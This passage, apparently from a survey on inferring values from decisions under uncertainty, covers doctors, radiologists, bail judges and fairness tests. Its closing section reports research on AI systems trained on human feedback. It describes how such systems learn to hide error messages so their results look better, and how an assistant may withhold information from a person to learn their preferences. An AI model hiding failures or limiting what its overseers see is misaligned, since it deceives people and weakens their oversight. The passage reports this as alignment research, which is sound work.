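For Δ = 0.001 and p_c = 1, the doctor's threshold t is within about 0.045 of c. If the doctor treats from 0.1 upwards, c is then between 0.055 and 0.145, so a missed heart attack is as bad as 6 to 17 needless treatments. With p_c = 0.1, t could differ from c by up to 0.14. Seeing more decisions would help the observer find t, but would not reduce the gap between t and c.

Something similar happens with people who are still learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches such a person choose repeatedly among the same actions. If the observer assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best action shrinks to zero, the observer can do nearly as well as the person by copying their latest choice, but can't in general learn how much better one action is than another.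 If the person's choices instead approach the Boltzmann formula, the observer can also learn the differences between the actions' rewards from how often the person chooses each action.

### Errors when the person is certain

Laidlaw and Russell argue that uncertainty also allows more realistic models of error. A doctor who is certain about every case can generally go wrong in only two ways, by slipping at random or by making the wrong decision every time. Neither is realistic when the patient is clearly having a heart attack. Under uncertainty, the doctor can make more believable mistakes, such as ignoring a test or giving it too little weight, and the observer may still be able to recover c exactly.

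Random slips could in principle reveal c even when every diagnosis is certain. Chan and colleagues proved that in some choices between two actions, a Boltzmann decision maker reveals everything about their rewards, although a perfect one would reveal nothing. With c = 0.1 and β = 20, the formula implies that the doctor treats 12% of the patients who are certainly healthy and almost never sends home one who is certainly having a heart attack. The observer could calculate c from these two rates. But real doctors surely don't treat one in eight of the patients they know to be healthy. If their slips come from causes like mixed-up charts, both kinds of mistake may be equally common, and the formula would then give c = 0.5 whatever the doctor's values are.

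## Checking the assumptions on real decisions and on behaviour over time

The methods so far assume that the doctor's probabilities are accurate, at least given the features the doctor uses. But people act on what they believe the risks are, and a record of their decisions does not show those beliefs.

### Beliefs that look like values

Suppose a doctor has c = 0.2 but believes that every patient's odds of a heart attack are twice the true odds. The odds are q/(1 − q), so a probability of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4. The doctor treats when the believed odds reach 1 to 4, which happens when the true odds are 1 to 8 and the true risk is 1/9. An accurate doctor with c = 1/9 makes exactly the same decisions, so an observer cannot distinguish the two doctors from any number of decisions. Yet the first doctor considers a missed heart attack as bad as four needless treatments, and the second considers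 it as bad as eight.

If the doctor multiplies all odds by k, the observer overestimates the weight of a missed heart attack, relative to a needless treatment, by the same factor. The observer can infer from the decisions only the product of k and the true weight.

This error is harder to notice than an ignored blood test, because a doctor who exaggerates every risk still ranks the patients correctly, so the decisions fit a single threshold perfectly. Any other distortion that preserves the ranking is hard to notice for the same reason.

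Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes a distortion of this kind. According to the theory, people tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, and feel losses more strongly than gains. If a doctor with c = 0.1 weighs a 5% risk as if it were 10%, the doctor treats patients whose risk is 5% or higher, and so seems to consider a missed heart attack as bad as 19 needless treatments instead of 9. Laidlaw and Russell leave the consequences of prospect theory for IDT to later work.

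One remedy is to measure beliefs separately, as Yamin and colleagues did by asking language models for probabilities. Hospital and court records seldom include decision-makers' probabilities, so economists who study them have had to find other ways to separate values from errors.

### Radiologists who diagnose pneumonia

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) studied 4.7 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration. The X-rays were taken between 1999 and 2015 and read by 3,199 radiologists. Each X-ray usually goes to whoever is on call, so radiologists who work at the same place and time get similar patients.

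The researchers counted a miss when a patient left without a diagnosis of pneumonia and received one within ten days. They could not count false diagnoses, because it is often impossible to tell whether a patient had pneumonia once they have taken antibiotics.

If the radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in c, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases, or just as many if all their extra diagnoses were wrong. But Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that for every 100 extra diagnoses, radiologists missed about 29 more cases. Some radiologists must therefore be better than others at telling who is ill. This conclusion depends on patients being assigned to radiologists nearly at random, but not on any particular formula for how radiologists decide.

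Measuring skill and preferences requires a formula. The researchers assumed that each patient's condition has an underlying severity and that the radiologist sees a noisy signal of it. Skill is the correlation between the severity and the signal. They also assumed that each radiologist picks the cutoff on the signal that minimises expected loss, given their own skill and how bad they consider a miss. Each radiologist's observed rates of diagnoses and misses determine the two unknowns, skill and preference.

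The average radiologist has a skill of 0.85 and considers a miss 6.7 times as bad as a needless diagnosis, which corresponds to c = 0.13. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles, skill ranges from 0.76 to 0.93, and the relative cost of a miss from 5.6 to 7.9. The researchers then simulated what would happen if everyone had the same skill or the same preferences:

| Difference removed | Reduction in variation of diagnosis rates | Reduction in variation of miss rates |
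|---|---|---|
| Skill | 39% | 78% |
| Preferences | 29% | No significant effect |

Each row comes from a separate simulation, so the percentages need not add up to 100.

Skill affects diagnosis rates partly because less skilled radiologists have good reason to be cautious. When a miss is almost seven times as bad as a needless diagnosis, a radiologist who often can't tell whether a patient is ill should diagnose more patients. An observer who assumed equal skill would mistake this caution for a stronger dislike of misses, and might try to correct it by imposing the same cutoff on everyone. In the simulations, doing so made the overall results worse, while raising the skill of the weakest radiologists improved them.

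However, the study does not fully separate beliefs from values, because it assumes that radiologists know how skilled they are. A radiologist who overestimates their skill will usually diagnose too few patients, and so will seem less worried about missed diagnoses than they really are. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu acknowledge that what they call preferences includes such errors.

### Judges who decide on bail

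Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks whether any values could explain a person's decisions if the person's beliefs were accurate. Rambachan studies judges in New York City who decide whether to detain or release defendants before trial. These judges are asked to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. The loss from detaining someone who would have appeared is c, on a scale where this loss and the loss from releasing someone who fails to appear sum to 1.

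The observer knows less here than in Laidlaw and Russell's model. Judges may learn things in the courtroom that nobody records, and the records show whether a defendant appears only if the judge released them. Rambachan showed that the observer needs two assumptions to detect mistakes:

- **Some recorded characteristics affect only the judge's estimate of the risk.** A judge may want to be more lenient with young defendants, for example, but treat a history of missed court dates purely as evidence. If every characteristic could affect the judge's values, the judge could have a different c for each kind of defendant, and almost any decisions would make sense.
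- **There is a limit on how many of the detained defendants would have failed to appear.** Without one, the observer could always suppose that the judge had excellent private information and detained only people who would have stayed away.

The limit comes from comparing judges, whom the courts assign to cases almost at random. Suppose that out of every 100 similar defendants, a strict judge releases 60, of whom 12 fail to appear, and a lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear. At most, all 10 defendants whom the lenient judge detains would also have failed to appear, so no more than 28 of the 100 would fail to appear if all were released. The strict judge's released defendants account for 12 of those 28, so at most 16 of the 40 whom the strict judge detains, or 40%, would have failed to appear.

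To look for contradictions, Rambachan then sorted defendants into ten bands by their risk, as predicted by a statistical model trained on defendants whom other judges had released. An accurate judge releases people only if their risk, given everything the judge knows, is at most c, and detains them only if it is at least c. So in every band, the released defendants' failure rate must be at most c, and the rate the detained defendants would have had if released must be at least c. If 45% of those released from the riskiest band fail to appear, while at most 30% of those detained from the safest band would have done so, c would have to be at least 45% and at most 30%, which is impossible. If there is no contradiction, the comparison gives a range for c, much as the sorted list of patients did for the doctor.

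Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) tested for such mistakes in the 25 judges with the most cases, who heard 243,118 cases between 2008 and 2013. After a correction for testing many judges at once, five failed the test when the judge's values could depend on the defendant's race and age, and eight failed when those values could depend on race and on whether the charge was a felony. When the researchers also counted a new arrest as a bad outcome, at least 64% failed.

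The judges who failed treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. All the largest contradictions involved the two safest or the two riskiest bands, and the researchers found none when they looked only at the middle bands.

These figures count only mistakes that the test can detect. A judge who doubled everyone's odds would pass, because the decisions would still fit a single threshold. Even for judges who fail, the data show only how their beliefs differ between groups of defendants. In an example from Rambachan, the true risks in two groups are 80% and 20%, so the odds for the first group are sixteen times those for the second. One judge believes the risks are 67% and 33%, and another believes they are 75% and 43%. Both underreact by the same amount, because each judge's odds for the first group are only four times those for the second. The second judge's odds are 1.5 times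 the first judge's for both groups, and the observer can't tell that difference from a difference in c.

A judge could also fail the test without making a mistake if the assumption about values is wrong. Suppose defendants with children to care for miss court more often, and judges are more reluctant to detain them. Family circumstances are not in the records, so these judges would seem to underestimate the risk. Rambachan and Ludwig got similar results with several assumptions about which recorded characteristics matter to judges, but an unrecorded characteristic could still matter.

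Separating mistakes from values matters when automating such decisions. Rambachan simulated an algorithm that replaced the mistaken judges only for the safest and riskiest defendants, where the mistakes occurred. It did at least as well as the judges, whatever relative weights the simulation gave to needless detention and failure to appear. Replacing the judges completely made the worst-case results up to 25% worse for some weights.

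### Comparing how someone treats different groups

Laidlaw and Russell suggest using IDT to test whether someone treats groups unequally. The observer splits the record of decisions by group, for example into patients with and without insurance, and estimates c for each group. If the doctor requires a higher risk of heart attack before treating uninsured patients, the doctor gives less weight to missing their heart attacks, or more weight to treating them needlessly.

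They relate this to a fairness standard called group calibration, or sufficiency. A decision rule meets the standard if it is equivalent to scoring each person and deciding "yes" above some cutoff, and if people with the same score are equally likely to need a "yes" whichever group they belong to. By Lemma 5.2, the rule satisfies group calibration if c is the same for every group, but not if two groups have different values of c and some cases have risks between those values.

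The first claim is correct, but the converse is false as stated. Suppose the doctor uses c = 0.3 for group A and c = 0.5 for group B:

| Group | c | Risks of untreated patients | Risks of treated patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | All 0.2 | Half 0.4, half 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | Half 0, half 0.4 | All 0.6 |

Suppose every treated patient has a score of 1 and every untreated patient has a score of 0. In both groups, 60% of patients with a score of 1 are having a heart attack, as are 20% of those with a score of 0. The rule therefore satisfies group calibration, although the groups have different thresholds and both include patients with a risk of 0.4, which lies between the two thresholds.

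The proof wrongly replaces the heart attack rate among group A's patients above the threshold with the rate among all patients above it. This is valid only if the two rates are equal. If the groups in the example are the same size and the doctor treats half of each, the rate among patients with risks above 0.3 is 60% in group A but 56% overall.

Read literally, the definition also lets the score depend on the group. If the two groups had no scores in common, any decision rule would satisfy the condition. The counterexample doesn't rely on this problem, because both groups use the same two scores.

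Comparing the thresholds directly still works. The doctor treats patients with a risk of 0.4 in group A and sends them home in group B. The observer can conclude that c is between 0.2 and 0.4 for group A and between 0.4 and 0.6 for group B, so the doctor uses a different threshold for each group. Comparing average outcomes misses this because the averages include patients far from the threshold, for whom the doctor would make the same decision in either group.

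A difference in thresholds may still come from beliefs. If a doctor has c = 0.5 for everyone but overestimates group A's odds by a factor of 2.3, the doctor would treat its members from a true risk of 0.3. The groups would receive unequal treatment whether the cause was a difference in c or a mistaken belief, but better information about the risks would help only with a mistaken belief.

### From one-off decisions to behaviour over time

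Laidlaw and Russell show that IDT is a special case of IRL in a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of someone who acts over time without seeing the full state of the world. Their version has two states, "heart attack" and "no heart attack", and two actions, treating the patient and sending the patient home. A new patient arrives at every step, whatever the doctor did with the last one. The doctor sees only the case x, forms a belief q(x) about the state, and receives a reward equal to minus the loss.

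Each decision then gives the observer one inequality, c ≤ q if the doctor treats at belief q and c ≥ q if the doctor sends the patient home. If the doctor is always certain, the only inequalities are c ≥ 0 and c ≤ 1. Decisions at beliefs between 0 and 1 add more inequalities, and enough of them can determine c as precisely as the observer likes.

This suggests that uncertainty could help with IRL more generally. The expected immediate reward of an action is an average of its rewards in the possible states, weighted by the person's belief. Someone who acts under many different beliefs therefore reveals how they rank many different averages of the same few unknown rewards. Laidlaw and Russell expect their insights to carry over to sequential decisions, but they don't prove this.

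Uncertainty cannot remove all the ambiguity of IRL, because the terms that potential shaping adds to the rewards cancel along every sequence of states, whatever the person can see.

Sequential behaviour also includes actions that change what the person knows. Suppose the doctor can order a perfect test before deciding, and the test adds a loss of 0.02 on the scale where a needless treatment has a loss of c = 0.1. For a patient with risk q, testing is better than treating at once if 0.02 < 0.1(1 − q), so for risks below 0.8. It is better than sending the patient home at once if 0.02 < 0.9q, so for risks above about 0.022. An observer who looked only at which patients the doctor treats without a test would conclude that c is 0.8, eight times its true value.

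An observer can learn about the doctor's preferences from the choice of whom to test, but not from the decisions after the test, because by then the doctor is certain. If testing adds a loss of k, the doctor switches from sending patients home to testing them at q = k/(1 − c), and from testing to treating at q = 1 − k/c. An observer who finds both points can solve for c and k. This works only if the observer knows that the doctor had the option to test and what the doctor believed at the time.

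Beliefs are harder to reconstruct when they build up over many steps, because the observer has to know everything the person has seen. People may also be learning what they like as they go. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed in 2026 that what the observer can infer then depends on how the person's choices improve.

### Feedback from people who see only part of the situation

Developers often train AI systems on human feedback, asking people which of two outputs or courses of action is better and rewarding the system for what people prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the evaluators see only part of what the system did. In its example, a system runs commands to install software. Evaluators rate an installation that fails with a visible error lower than one that fails just as badly but hides the error message.

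If the training method assumes that evaluators see everything, it rewards the system for how good its behaviour looks. Lang and colleagues proved that this can lead a system to make its results look better than they are, or to spend too much effort on making a good impression.

A method that accounts for the evaluators' beliefs can do better, but it may still be unable to determine what they value. Suppose that whenever evaluators see a log without errors, they think there is a 90% chance that the installation worked and a 10% chance that it failed unnoticed. An observer can then learn only a weighted average of the values of these two outcomes from their ratings. A range of beliefs helps, as in IDT, because a second kind of log that led evaluators to different probabilities would provide another equation and let the observer separate the two values.

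But the overall effect of partial information differs between the two settings. In IDT, a doctor who knows the right answer reveals nothing about c. Evaluators who see everything can reveal a great deal, because they compare outcomes that differ in value and, under the usual model of noisy choice, how often they choose each outcome shows how large the difference is. Hiding part of the situation from them can therefore make their preferences harder to infer.

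Lang and Forré (2025) develop this approach further in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They analyse when a model of the evaluators' beliefs is good enough to recover their values, and make a preliminary proposal that the internal representations of large AI models might provide such a model.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) found in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an AI assistant that shares a person's goals can have reason to limit what the person sees. One reason is to learn what the person wants when the person considers only the immediate results of their choices.

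In the doctor's case, suppose an assistant has a perfect test result for a patient whose risk the doctor puts at 0.2, but the assistant doesn't know whether the doctor's c is 0.1 or 0.4. If it shows the result, the doctor makes the right decision either way and the assistant learns nothing about c. If it hides the result, the doctor treats the patient if c = 0.1 and sends the patient home if c = 0.4. The assistant then learns c, but the expected loss for this patient is 0.08 if c = 0.1 and 0.12 if c = 0.4. That loss could be worth accepting, by the doctor's own standards, if the assistant will later make many uncertain decisions on the doctor's behalf.

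Emmons and colleagues showed that this incentive disappears if the person can tell the assistant their preferences, or acts optimally with the assistant's need to learn in mind. Other reasons to interfere can remain. For example, someone who chooses with Boltzmann noise may make better choices when they see less.
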